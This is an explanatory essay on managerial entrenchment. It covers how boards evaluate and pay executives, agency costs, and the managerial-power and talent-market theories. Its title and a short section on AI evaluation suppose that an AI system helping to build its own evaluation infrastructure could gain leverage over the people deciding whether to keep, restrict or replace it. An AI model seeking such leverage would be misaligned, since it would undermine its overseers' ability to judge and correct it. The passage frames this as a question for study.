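# Managerial entrenchment: how executives influence the boards that evaluate them, and whether AI systems could do the same

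## How boards evaluate executives, and what entrenchment means

Managerial entrenchment is a problem in corporate governance, the laws, stock-exchange rules and customs that determine who runs a company and who can remove them. An executive is entrenched when the company would find them hard to remove even though a better replacement exists. In a public company, one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange, the board of directors hires the chief executive, reviews their work, sets their pay and can dismiss them. But the chief executive usually sits on the same board, knows more about the business than the other directors, and often has some say in choosing them. Most of the research concerns large American companies.

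### Who owns a public company

Shareholders own a public company, and each ordinary share normally carries one vote. They elect directors and vote on a few major decisions, such as mergers, but leave others to run the business.

Asset managers, which invest other people's savings, held 65% of American listed equity in 2024, according to the OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship*, a survey of large investors by an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Giné (2025) reports in *How Institutional Investors Have Changed Governance Mechanisms Around The World* that three of these managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, rank among the top five shareholders at 90% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. These owners have the votes to replace a board. But much of the money is in index funds, which hold every company on a published list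 and cannot sell the ones that perform badly. The OECD points out that the manager of such a fund must pay for research to cast an informed vote, and that its fees barely rise if one of its many holdings does better. It therefore has little reason to find out whether a board should be replaced.

Share ownership is more concentrated in much of the world. In 44% of listed firms, the three largest shareholders together hold more than half of the equity, according to OECD figures reproduced by IESE, a Spanish business school. A controlling shareholder, meaning a person, family or company with enough votes to choose the board alone, can have a chief executive removed quickly. But if a founder is both controlling shareholder and chief executive, the other shareholders cannot vote the founder out.

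### What the board and its committees decide

The New York Stock Exchange requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent (NYSE, 2026). An independent director has no job at the company and no disqualifying financial or family tie to it. Under the exchange's fixed tests, for example, a person is not independent if they worked for the company in the past three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, excluding directors' fees and pensions. The board then judges whether the director has any other "material relationship" with the company. The fixed tests do not cover who proposed the director or whether the director and the chief executive are friends.

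The nominating committee and the compensation committee matter most in evaluating executives, and the NYSE requires both to consist entirely of independent directors. The nominating committee looks for people qualified to join the board, selects or recommends the candidates for the next election, and oversees the evaluation of the board and management. The compensation committee approves the goals relevant to the chief executive's pay, evaluates the chief executive against them, and sets the pay on that basis, either alone or with the other independent directors. It can hire its own consultants at the company's expense. It must consider a consultant's ties to management before choosing one, but it may choose a consultant who is not independent. The full board decides whether to dismiss the chief executive.

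Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's guide, compares the NYSE's rules with Nasdaq's, which are similar. If a company has no nominating committee, Nasdaq lets a majority of the independent directors choose the director candidates. It also bars chief executives from being present while directors discuss or vote on the chief executive's pay, whereas the NYSE's commentary expressly allows discussion of that pay with the full board. Both exchanges require directors to meet regularly without management present. A company in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes does not need a majority of independent directors or either independent committee.

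Most large American companies have a fairly strict formal separation between the chief executive and the people who judge the chief executive's performance and decide whether the appointment continues. The rules cover who sits on the committees and who votes, but do much less about where the directors came from or who prepared the papers they read.

### How directors reach the ballot

The nominating committee draws up a list of candidates, normally one for each open seat, and the board adopts it as its slate. The company then sends shareholders a proxy statement describing the candidates and a form for voting without attending the meeting. Anyone who wants different directors has to recruit a rival slate and pay for a campaign. Bebchuk and Fried (2003) observed in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* that such challenges are exceedingly rare and that management's slate is typically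 the only one. Since September 2022, a federal rule has made contests a little easier by letting shareholders pick individual candidates from both sides on a single form, though challengers still have to find candidates and fund the campaign.

Many American companies use plurality voting, under which the candidates with the most votes take the seats, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Others ask a director who receives less than half of the votes to offer to resign, but the board may refuse the resignation. In *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), of the voting adviser Glass Lewis, counted 63 American nominees who failed to win majority support. Only four had left their boards by late August, and boards had refused the resignations of 11 others.

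Even a symbolic defeat is unusual. The average director in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market by value, won 95.4% support in the first half of 2026, according to *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), a review by the law firm Cooley. *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026), a running tally by the data vendor Boardroom Alpha, found that directors received less than half support in 18 of 8,167 votes, or about one in 450. ISS, another firm that advises large investors how to vote, nevertheless opposed 11.6% of the Russell 3000 nominees.

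Shareholders might give directors 95% support because they have no real choice, or because nominating committees mostly put forward competent people and drop the weak ones beforehand. Either way, elections seldom remove directors, so shareholders will rarely undo any influence a chief executive has over the slate.

### The agency problem

The economist Gardiner Means described the same process in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). At election time, a small shareholder could stay silent, attend the meeting with a vote too small to matter, or sign the vote over to a committee that management had appointed. Management could therefore "virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, in which the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

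Means studied who could in practice choose the board at each of the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. He classified 44% of the companies, with 58% of the combined wealth of all 200, as under "management control", meaning that no shareholder was large enough to dominate the company. These percentages are rough, because Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and called many of the classifications careful guesses. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, which had no dominant shareholder, the largest holder had 0.34% of the shares and the top twenty had 2.7%. Means and Adolf Berle, a lawyer, used this material in a 1932 book, and "Berle and Means" has been shorthand ever since for the separation of ownership from control.

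One case in the article shows how much effort it could take to remove an executive. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery, and the whole board supported him. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers, wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense, and won with 65% of the votes cast. Means noted that people already in control can charge the cost of such a fight to the company, while a challenger pays out of pocket.

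Since Means wrote, the rise of large institutional investors has made it possible for a challenger to win by persuading a modest number of professional investors. In 2021, according to the OECD, the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on Exxon Mobil's board with less than 0.02% of the company's shares, after index funds and pension funds backed its candidates. Such a win would have been close to impossible under the conditions Means described, and it is still an exception.

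Economists now treat all this as an instance of something more general. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves handing over some authority to decide. If both care about their own welfare, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Shareholders are the principals in a public company and its managers are the agents. Jensen and Meckling then defined agency costs as a sum:

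agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and constrain the agent through inspection, budgets, pay schemes and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for instance by hiring an outside auditor. The residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best. If a company spends $2 million on monitoring, its managers spend $1 million on bonding, and poor decisions still cost the owners $5 million, agency costs total $8 million. If another $3 million of monitoring would recover only $1 million of the loss, the owners are better off accepting it. Even a company that works as well as it can may therefore have some misbehaviour, so evidence that executives sometimes serve themselves does not show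 that a board has failed.

Jensen and Meckling also insisted that the problem exists in all organizations and all cooperative efforts, including universities, government bureaus and unions. Writers have disagreed about which form of the problem matters most. According to *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Berle and Means worried chiefly about managers who enrich themselves through dealings with the company, and looked to the law for remedies, while Jensen and Meckling considered wasteful perks and favored private remedies such as financial incentives.

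Boards are one of the main ways shareholders monitor executives. But directors are also agents, who spend the shareholders' money, seldom own much of the company, and generally want another term. The central dispute in this field is whether that makes them lenient toward chief executives.

### Entrenchment and deserved long tenure

Owners can dismiss an executive who wastes money, as long as the executive is not entrenched. Entrenchment differs from most other agency problems because it takes away this remedy.

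Long service alone is poor evidence of it. The test is whether the executive would stay if a better replacement were available, and "better" has to allow for replacement cost, meaning what the company loses by making the change: the search, the severance pay, the disruption, and whatever only the departing executive knows or can run. Write *I* for the value of the company under the incumbent, *R* for its value under the best available replacement, and *C* for the replacement cost. A board that acts for shareholders makes the change when

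*R* − *C* > *I*

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion under the incumbent and $10.3 billion under the best candidate, and the change would cost $100 million. Replacing the incumbent would gain the owners $200 million. If the incumbent stays anyway, and would keep staying in such cases, the incumbent is entrenched, which costs the owners $200 million. If the change would instead cost $400 million, the board would be right to keep the incumbent.

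However, executives can affect *C*. Suppose most of the $400 million arises because the chief executive has kept the largest customers as personal contacts and has never let a deputy learn the business. The board's calculation still favours keeping the chief executive, but the chief executive has influenced the result. This is a form of leverage, which means any way the person being evaluated can change the evaluators' decision other than by performing better. Influence over who the evaluators are, or what they get to read, is also leverage.

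An excellent executive can be entrenched, because the test is what would happen if the company had reason to replace them. Suppose two chief executives have each served for twenty years and are each the best person for the job. The first has a board that regularly looks at outside candidates and would replace the executive if it found a better one, while the second holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Their records may be identical until someone better comes along or one of them starts to fail. This also makes entrenchment hard to measure, since nobody can observe how the company would have done under someone it did not hire. Researchers rely on indirect signs, such as how often boards dismiss chief executives after bad years.

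Three other terms come up often in that research. On a staggered board, only some of the directors, usually a third, stand for election each year, so a challenger needs two annual elections to win a majority. A poison pill lets all shareholders except a hostile bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level, which makes the takeover far more expensive. Say-on-pay is an advisory shareholder vote on executive pay; Cooley put average support at 92% in 2026.

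### How organizations evaluate AI systems

An organization that builds or uses an AI system has to make a similar decision about it. Before release, the developer tests the system on tasks with known answers and tries to provoke dangerous or dishonest behaviour. People grade some of the output, and software, often another AI model, grades much of the rest. Once the system is in use, staff and automated monitors check samples of its work. Managers then decide whether to keep the system, restrict what it may do, or replace it with another. The code, test sets, graders and reports behind that decision make up the evaluation infrastructure. An AI system used inside the organization may help to write or run parts of it, much as a chief executive's staff prepare the papers for a board meeting. Whether such a system could gain leverage over the people who decide its future, comparable to executives'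 leverage over boards, depends in part on how much leverage executives really have.

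## The view that executives influence the boards that set their pay and tenure

Americans have criticised executive pay for nearly a century, but according to *CEO Pay Redux*, a law review article, the criticism has had a systematic theory behind it only since the early 2000s. That theory, the managerial-power view, holds that executives shape their own pay and tenure because boards do not bargain with them at arm's length, as strangers with opposed interests would. *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation* (Bebchuk, Fried and Walker, 2002) gave the first full account. Bebchuk and Fried developed it in the 2003 article cited earlier and in a book, *Pay without Performance* (2004).

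The theory's central term, "rent", means whatever an executive receives above what they would get under the contract that is best for shareholders. If that contract would pay $8 million and the board pays $11 million, the rent is $3 million. Bebchuk and colleagues limit the theory to public companies without a controlling shareholder, and they accept that competition for able executives also affects pay. They don't think directors are unusually weak or dishonest. In a 2005 overview of the book, also called *Pay without Performance*, Bebchuk and Fried wrote that they would expect much the same behaviour if different people filled every board seat under the same rules.

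### Why a director might give way

Directors generally want to keep their seats, which bring pay, prestige and business contacts. Bebchuk and Fried cite average director pay of $152,626 in 2001 at the 200 largest American companies. To keep a seat, a director needs a place on the board's slate. In 1998, only 27% of 1,500 large and mid-sized companies surveyed had a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors. The NYSE now requires such a committee, but Bebchuk and Fried expected this reform to weaken the chief executive's influence without ending it. Directors have to work closely with the chief executive, so a committee will seldom nominate someone the chief executive opposes, and that person would probably decline anyway.

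The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen had argued that the market for directors encourages them to monitor executives. Most outside directors run companies, and they can show their skill by monitoring another company well. Bebchuk and colleagues doubted that this matters much, because outsiders can hardly tell which member of a large board did the good work and judge an executive mainly on the executive's own company. Other chief executives also have a say in who joins their boards, and they may well avoid a director known for fighting over pay.

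Chief executives can also do directors favours. They can support higher fees for the whole board or use company money to benefit individual directors. Bebchuk and Fried noted that the listing rules in force in 2005 let a company pay an independent director up to $100,000 on top of the usual fees. The company could also pay any amount to the director's relatives in non-executive jobs, and give any amount to a charity the director ran. Such favours need not be bribes to influence a director, who may find it awkward to contest a chief executive's bonus just after the chief executive has arranged a generous donation to the director's favourite hospital.

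Loyalty can have the same effect without any favour. Chief executives have often helped recruit their directors, and were already friends with some of them. Once on the board, directors treat the chief executive as a colleague and as the company's leader, and find it hard to become the opposing side in a negotiation. Many directors are also current or former chief executives, and people who have benefited from a type of pay tend to believe in it. In 1998, a quarter of compensation committee members were serving chief executives.

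Bebchuk and colleagues describe a related custom they call "support or fire". Most directors think their main duty is to judge whether the chief executive is good enough and to find a replacement if not. They are expected to back a chief executive they keep, and arguing over the pay of one who is doing an adequate job goes against that expectation. A board can therefore be willing to dismiss a failing chief executive and still overpay an adequate one.

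Even a director who wants to bargain over pay has to rely on figures that come largely from management. When Bebchuk and colleagues wrote, the company's personnel department, which reports to the chief executive, usually hired the consultant who advised the compensation committee. The consultant's firm often had larger contracts with the same company. A consultant could not recommend an absurd pay package, but could choose which companies to use for comparison. Bebchuk and Fried report that in good years consultants argued that pay should follow performance, and in bad years that it should follow what other companies paid.

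Comparing pay across companies also pushes it up by itself. Of 100 large companies in one review, 96 compared their executives' pay with that of a peer group, and a large majority of those aimed for the middle of the group or higher. In a hypothetical group of five companies that pay 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 million dollars, the average is 10 million. If the two lowest-paying companies raise their pay to the middle figure, the average rises to 10.6 million, even though no executive has performed better.

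Finally, giving way to executives on pay costs a director little. Suppose a director owns 0.01% of a company worth $10 billion, a stake of $1 million. If the board overpays its executives by $100 million, the director's shares lose about $10,000 in value. Opposing the package could cost the director a seat worth $150,000 a year. The threat of a takeover hardly changes this calculation, because the overpayment lowers the company's value by only 1%. Even Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar who believed strongly that takeovers discipline managers, thought a bidder needed to see a potential gain of about 20%.

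Kevin Murphy, an economist who studies pay, objected that much of this cannot apply to a chief executive hired from outside, who has no power over the board while negotiating the contract. Bebchuk and Fried replied that directors know the candidate will soon influence their fees and renomination, and that failed talks would embarrass the directors and force them to restart the search. They conceded that these talks are closer to arm's length than talks with a sitting chief executive. This seems a substantial concession, because two of the main reasons directors give way, loyalty and past favours, are mostly absent at that stage.

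### Outrage and hidden pay

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that executives do not take far more from such compliant directors because outsiders would be outraged. A package that looks indefensible embarrasses the directors who approved it and makes large investors less willing to side with the incumbents in a takeover or a contested election. The anger has to spread beyond a few specialists to people whose opinion directors care about, such as big investors, journalists and their own social circle. The limit on an executive's pay therefore depends on how bad it looks, which may have little to do with how much it costs. Core, Guay and Thomas (2005), in a review of the book, summarised this constraint as one that limits only extreme cases.

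Some evidence suggests that criticism restrains executive pay. Companies whose pay policies drew negative coverage in the business press in 1992–1994 gave smaller pay increases than other companies. Another study found that chief executives' annual pay fell by an average of $2.7 million over the two years after shareholders proposed resolutions criticising it, even though the resolutions were not binding and rarely passed. This second result is less secure, because the study of press coverage found no significant effect from shareholder proposals.

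If appearances limit pay, executives gain from pay that is hard to see. Bebchuk and Fried call this "camouflage", and their main example is retirement pay. In the early 2000s, companies had to report salary, bonuses and options in the summary table that journalists and researchers relied on, but they did not have to put a dollar value on retirement pay. Bebchuk and Robert Jackson estimated the missing figures for large companies. About two-thirds of chief executives had a company pension. Among those who had recently left or were near retirement age, the median pension was worth $15 million, about a third of everything they had earned in the job. Counting pensions raised the share of their pay that came as fixed annual sums from 16% to 39%.

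Deferred pay, which the company holds back and pays out later with a return, was even harder to value. Bebchuk and Fried thought even a careful analyst could not estimate its value from companies' disclosures. Tax does not seem to explain the use of executive pensions or deferred pay. Ordinary employees' pensions carry a large tax subsidy, but most executive pensions and deferred pay only moved the tax bill from the executive to the company.

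Loans could hide pay as well. More than three-quarters of the 1,500 largest American companies lent money to their executives before Congress banned the practice in 2002. The telecoms company WorldCom lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, over $400 million at 2.15% interest, when he would have paid more than 5% elsewhere. On a balance of $400 million, that difference is worth more than $11 million a year. WorldCom left this benefit out of the pay table, arguing that 2.15% was a market rate because the company itself could borrow at that rate.

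Severance is easier to see, but executives receive it when public anger can do them little harm. Executives pushed out by their boards typically received two or three years' pay, however badly they had performed. When Jill Barad resigned under pressure from the toymaker Mattel, her contract entitled her to $26.4 million and more than $700,000 a year in retirement. Although the contract didn't require it, the board also forgave a $4.2 million loan, paid her $3.3 million to cover the tax on another forgiven loan, and let her keep options she had not yet earned.

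These examples reflect the rules at the time, some of which have since changed. In 2006, for instance, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, required companies to add the yearly growth in pension value to the pay table. If the theory is right, such reforms should reduce the rents that depend on concealment and encourage executives to seek other kinds.

Bebchuk and Fried think the rents executives extract may cost shareholders less than the weakened incentives that come with them. A pension that stays the same whether the company thrives or fails gives an executive no reason to work harder. If a board chooses such a pension because it is hard to see, shareholders pay for it and also lose the effort that a better contract would have produced.

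### What a well-functioning board would not produce

Bebchuk and Fried look for evidence of rents in practices that would make little sense for a board that served shareholders. They do not treat high pay as evidence, because such a board might also pay executives a great deal.

A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the market rises by 30% and the company's shares by only 15%, the executive still makes money, even though the company did worse than most. A board could avoid this by tying the option price to an industry index or, if it wanted most executives to receive something, to the performance of companies near the bottom of the industry. Only about 5% of the 250 largest American companies used any such design in 2001. Nearly all of the 250 set the option price at the share price on the day of the grant, although the best price should vary with the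 executive's wealth, the company's risks and other factors. Companies also usually let executives sell the shares as soon as they had earned the options, which removed the incentive the options were meant to create.

Payments like Mattel's are also hard to explain. A board that can dismiss an executive under the contract does not need to pay more than the contract requires, and paying more leads the next executive to expect a comfortable exit after failing. Bebchuk and Fried admit that an extra payment can sometimes help shareholders, if several directors are so loyal to the executive that they will not vote for dismissal without it, but in that case the payment is necessary only because of the executive's influence.

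The theory also predicts that executives will earn more, or earn pay that depends less on results, where the board is weak, where no large outside shareholder is watching, and where the company is well protected from takeovers. Takeover protection is a useful test because a board bargaining for shareholders should pay a protected executive less, since most people will accept somewhat lower pay for a safer job. Bebchuk and Fried cite studies in which pay rose instead; a later section examines the evidence on pay.

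### Making a successor worth less

The executives described so far benefit from a board that is too friendly to bargain with them. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, showed that executives can gain leverage even over directors who would gladly replace them, by investing the company's money in assets that are worth more under their management than under anyone else's.

Suppose a chief executive must choose between two projects. Project A is worth 100 to the company under any competent manager. Project B is worth 95 under the incumbent, who knows that business well, and 80 under a successor. The company should choose A, but then the board can replace the incumbent at no loss, and the incumbent has no basis for demanding extra pay.

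If the incumbent chooses B, the company is 5 worse off, but dismissing the incumbent would now cost it another 15. The incumbent can use that gap to negotiate, and if the two sides split it evenly, the incumbent gets 7.5 in extra pay. That leaves shareholders with 87.5 instead of 100, with 5 wasted and 7.5 going to the incumbent. The board may realise by now that B was a mistake, but it would still be right to keep the incumbent, because a successor would leave shareholders with only 80, even before being paid. The incumbent could also take the benefit as freedom instead of money, for instance by running B so carelessly that it is worth only 85.

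Owning shares would not change the incumbent's choice unless the stake were very large. An incumbent with 1% of the shares loses 0.125 on them by choosing B but gains 7.5 in pay. With these numbers, the incumbent would need to own more than 60% of the company to do better by choosing A.

Shleifer and Vishny's model makes the same point for an investment of any size. Let *x* be the amount of investment, *p* its cost per unit, and *b*(*x*) the profit it produces per unit of managerial skill, which rises with *x* but ever more slowly. The incumbent has skill *a*, and the best available successor has a lower skill, *s*. The company's value before it pays its manager is then

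value under the incumbent = *a* · *b*(*x*) − *p* · *x*

value under the successor = *s* · *b*(*x*) − *p* · *x*

The board negotiates pay after the company has spent the money, so the cost is the same in both lines and drops out of the difference:

gap = (*a* − *s*) · *b*(*x*)

The incumbent's pay rises with this gap. Shareholders want the company to invest until one more unit adds as much profit as it costs, that is, until *a* · *b*′(*x*) = *p*, where *b*′(*x*) is the extra profit per unit of skill from a little more investment. At that point, investing slightly more costs shareholders almost nothing but still widens the gap and so raises the incumbent's pay. An incumbent with a small shareholding will therefore keep investing past that point.

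The result depends on the investment being hard to undo. If a successor could turn project B back into A at a cost of 2, the company would be worth 98 without the incumbent, and the incumbent would lose their leverage. Hiring extra staff gives an executive little protection, because a successor can dismiss them. A specialised plant that the company could sell only at a heavy loss gives much more. The result also depends on the board approving the investment, either because directors cannot judge it in advance or because they trust the executive's strategy.

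Shleifer and Vishny thought that people at all levels of an organization could make themselves hard to replace. A secretary can keep files in a way nobody else understands, and a plant manager can always be halfway through a project that only they can finish. An executive can make promises to key staff or customers instead of giving them written contracts, so they may leave when the executive does. Their example was Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross left. Ross was Warner's chief executive and one of the highest-paid in the country.

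This could explain why a company's share price sometimes jumps when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though dismissing the same person might have been a mistake. A dismissed executive can take the relationships elsewhere. After a death, the company probably keeps many of them and no longer has to pay the executive's high compensation.

Bebchuk and Fried see generous severance pay as a sign of executives' influence over the board, but Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a board might offer it so that executives have less reason to protect themselves with bad investments. The same payment could fit either explanation.

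### Whether evidence could count against the theory

Shleifer and Vishny acknowledged that managers may simply choose the projects they enjoy, a rival explanation they would find extremely difficult to reject. A chief executive who loves railroads will build too many of them whether or not job security is a concern.

More broadly, the managerial-power view can accommodate almost any pay pattern. A critic can read high pay as rent, modest pay as fear of outrage, a complicated package as camouflage, and a standard one as a convention that nobody will question. Bratton, in *The Academic Tournament over Executive Compensation*, a review of the book, pointed out that no economic theory specifies the terms of an optimal pay deal. Rent is the excess over that optimum, so nobody can measure it directly. Among other reviewers, Core, Guay and Thomas argued that large payments unconnected to performance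 are sometimes sensible, and Jeffrey Gordon and Bengt Holmström thought that options that reward a rising market might be too.

The average pay of chief executives in the S&P 500 rose from $3.5 million in 1992 to $14.7 million in 2000 after inflation, according to Bebchuk and Fried. Murphy and another economist, Brian Hall, objected that chief executives had been losing power over boards during those years, so their pay should have fallen if power determined it. Bebchuk and Fried doubted that power had declined, because takeover defences had grown stronger. They attributed the rise partly to pressure from regulators and investors to use options, which executives accepted without giving up much cash. They also argued that rising share prices helped justify higher pay, and that shareholders who were getting richer were slower to take offence. This is plausible, but nobody had measured outrage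 separately, so they could have given a similar explanation if pay had stayed flat.

In their 2005 overview, Bebchuk and Fried's general reply is that critics have put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Economists presume arm's-length bargaining and then ask whether anyone can rule it out. Given how boards set pay, Bebchuk and Fried think those who deny that executives have much influence should have to show it. They add that their "smoking gun" was the link between power and pay, the habit of choosing forms of pay that hide the amount, and the gifts to departing executives, rather than the amount of pay itself. The theory can be tested despite this camouflage, since researchers who read the filings can see pay that the public may not notice.

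The argument about the burden of proof makes influence plausible, but it cannot show how large the rents are. The evidence on hidden pay has a similar weakness, because calling a pension or an option plan inefficient requires knowing what an efficient one would have been. The prediction about who earns more is easier to test. It would cast serious doubt on the theory if executives with strong takeover protection earned less than similar executives without it, or if having a large outside shareholder made no difference to pay.

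## The view that the market for talent explains executive pay

Supporters of the talent-market view hold that executive pay mainly reflects competition for scarce ability and contracts that serve shareholders. They accept that boards make mistakes and that some executives exploit them. But they argue that a board bargaining hard for shareholders would often agree to much the same pay, because able executives have other offers and are expensive to motivate.

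### Why a careful board might pay a great deal

Optimal contracting is the theory that boards design pay to leave shareholders with as much as possible after paying the executive. *CEO Pay Redux* sets out two conditions for such a contract. Under the participation constraint, the job must be worth at least as much to the executive as the best alternative. Under the incentive constraint, the executive must gain more by serving shareholders than by pursuing private aims.

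An example adapted from the article shows that meeting the incentive constraint can cost far more than meeting the participation constraint. An executive who could earn $5 million elsewhere runs a project that brings in $1 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project has an 80% chance of success if the executive concentrates on it, but only a 60% chance if they spend time on a pet interest, which is worth $4 million to them. The board can see whether the project succeeded but not how the executive spent their time.

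A salary of $5 million would attract the executive, who would then pursue the pet interest, because the salary arrives either way. Suppose the board instead pays only a bonus of *b* million dollars if the project succeeds. The executive will concentrate on the project if

0.8*b* ≥ 0.6*b* + 4

so the bonus must be at least $20 million. Expected pay is then $16 million, more than three times what the executive could earn elsewhere. Shareholders still prefer this contract, which leaves them $784 million on average, compared with $595 million under the salary. The calculation assumes that the executive cannot pay the company back after a failure, which would let the board recover some of the cost.

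Economists call the extra $11 million an "agency rent". It is not a rent in Bebchuk and Fried's sense, because no cheaper contract would serve shareholders as well. But the contract could easily look unfair to outsiders, since an executive who did everything right would have a 20% chance of getting nothing, while a distracted one would have a 60% chance of getting $20 million.

Executives also dislike risk, so a board that pays them in shares or bonuses has to offer more than it would if it paid them in salary. Core, Guay and Thomas review Bebchuk and Fried's book in *Is U.S. CEO Compensation Inefficient Pay Without Performance?* They stress that an optimal contract is only the best one a board can achieve, given the costs of writing and enforcing it.

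This view can explain why chief executives of larger companies usually own a smaller percentage of the shares, which might otherwise suggest that their boards are lenient. Edmans, Gabaix and Landier (2007), in *A Calibratable Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium*, calculated that this pattern is consistent with efficient contracts. Good decisions can add more dollars of value at a larger company, so a smaller percentage can provide as strong an incentive. If an executive raises a company's value by 1%, a 1% stake in a $1 billion company gains $100,000, while a 0.1% stake in a $50 billion company gains $500,000.

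### How companies compete for executives

Optimal contracting takes the executive's outside offers as given. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, Gabaix and Landier (2008) modeled the market those offers come from. Their model covers each executive's total pay but not incentives.

Suppose the better of two executives would add 0.1% more to the value of any company. That is worth $10 million to a $10 billion company and $100 million to a $100 billion company, so the larger company can outbid the smaller one. The same holds for every pair of companies, so the best executive goes to the largest company, the second best to the second largest, and so on.

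Pay depends on the gaps between neighbours in this ranking. Company 250 could try to hire executive 249, who must therefore earn more than executive 250 by about what the extra talent is worth to a company of that size. If the gap in pay were smaller, company 250 would bid for the better executive. If it were larger, company 249 would save money by taking the cheaper one. In symbols,

*w*′(*n*) = *C* · *S*(*n*)^γ · *T*′(*n*)

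Here *n* is the rank, *w*(*n*) is pay, *S*(*n*) is the company's size and *T*(*n*) is the executive's talent. The prime marks the change from one rank to the next, and *C* measures how much talent affects a company's value. If γ is 1, talent raises that value by the same percentage at large and small companies.

Adding up these gaps from the bottom of the ranking gives each executive's pay. To do this, Gabaix and Landier had to know how fast size and talent fall with rank. Size is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, with α close to 1, so the tenth-largest company is about a tenth as large as the largest. Nobody can measure talent so directly. They used a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest values in a large population, which implies that for most common distributions the gaps near the top are proportional to *n*^(β − 1). For large companies, the sum is then

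*w* = *D* · *S*₀^(β/α) · *S*^(γ − β/α)

where *S* is the company's own size and *S*₀ is the size of a reference company, the 250th largest. *D* is the same for every company and reflects how scarce talent is and how much it matters. Gabaix and Landier set α and γ to 1 and β to 2/3, which gives

pay = *D* · (reference size)^(2/3) · (own size)^(1/3)

A company eight times larger than another therefore pays twice as much, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If one company grows sixfold while the others stay the same, the formula gives only 1.8 times the pay. If all companies grow sixfold, pay also grows sixfold (6^(2/3) × 6^(1/3) = 6), because every company is then willing to pay more for the same number of good executives.

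This fits what happened in the United States from 1980 to 2003, when the average value of the 500 largest companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold after inflation. Across the 1,000 largest companies in 1992–2004, Gabaix and Landier estimated exponents of 0.72 for reference size and 0.37 for own size. These are close to the predicted 2/3 and 1/3, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because they chose β to fit the known relation between size and pay. The data were also consistent with the two exponents adding up to 1, which is the more demanding test.

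The financial crisis provided new data for testing the model. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that company values fell by 17% in 2007–2009 and chief executives' pay fell by 28%. In 2009–2011, values rose by 19% and pay rose by 22%. Pay moved in the direction the model predicts both times, though it fell much further than predicted.

The model implies that top chief executives differ very little in talent. If the 250th-largest company could have the best chief executive for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million for a company worth $25 billion. Yet the best executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th. This shows how competition could turn tiny differences in talent into large differences in pay. It does not show that executives are worth what they earn, because Gabaix and Landier inferred the differences in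 talent from pay, assuming that companies pay what talent is worth to them.

They also tested whether weak governance affected pay, using an index of takeover defences and limits on shareholders' rights. A large deterioration of two standard deviations was associated with about 11% higher pay. That supports the managerial-power view, but the effect is tiny compared with a sixfold rise in pay. However, the index is a rough measure, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

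Managerial power could nevertheless play a larger role in their model. If a tenth of companies decided to pay twice as much as others of their size, the pay of all chief executives would roughly double, because other companies would have to match the new offers to keep their executives. If a tenth paid half as much, pay would fall by only 9%. A careful board that pays the market rate could therefore still pay more than it would if every board were careful.

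### Chief executives and other high earners

Kaplan's *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* compares chief executives with similar people who have no board to capture. If chief executives' pay rose because they had captured their boards, these other people should not have done as well. In 2010, the average chief executive in the S&P 500 received a package worth just over $10 million, about twice the average income of the top 0.1% of American taxpayers, and the ratio had been about the same in 1994. Top lawyers' pay had grown by roughly the same percentage as chief executives' pay, and the 25 highest-earning hedge fund managers regularly made more than all 500 chief executives together.

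This makes it hard to blame weak boards for the whole increase. But the comparison does not show that chief executives' pay is right, because the other groups may also earn more than they are worth, for instance if investors cannot tell a skilled fund manager from a lucky one. The comparison also works better for the start and end of the period than for the years between. Relative to the top 0.1%, chief executives' pay rose sharply until 2001 and then fell until 2007, its lowest point from 1993 to 2010. Kaplan calls this a puzzle and thinks tax and political factors probably contributed to both the rise and the fall.

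Kaplan also accepts that managerial power may explain some extreme packages. Gabaix and Landier say their theory concerns typical pay and that power probably matters more for the outliers.

### Objections to the managerial-power account

Core and colleagues agree with Bebchuk and Fried that powerful executives earn more, but deny that this shows boards have failed. Directors may know that an executive has a strong bargaining position and write the contract that best limits the cost. This argument is persuasive when the executive's power comes from ability that rivals would pay for, but less so when it comes from helping to choose the directors. In that case, the contract is the best available only if shareholders have to accept the executive's influence over the board.

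Their other main objection is that Bebchuk and Fried concentrate on annual pay, although most of an executive's incentives come from shares and options already held. Figures in Frydman and Saks's *Executive Compensation* (2010) support this. In 2000–2005, a 1% rise in a large company's value made the median top executive about $228,000 richer. A 20% fall would have cost that executive roughly $4.5 million, more than the median annual pay of $4.1 million.

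Such holdings motivate executives only while they keep them. Weisbach (2006) also reviewed the book, in *Optimal Executive Compensation vs. Managerial Power*, and found it hard to reconcile optimal contracting with executives' freedom to sell their shares early or offset the risk with other trades. Weisbach thought hidden pay was the most persuasive evidence, since a board that had agreed a good contract would have no reason to disguise it.

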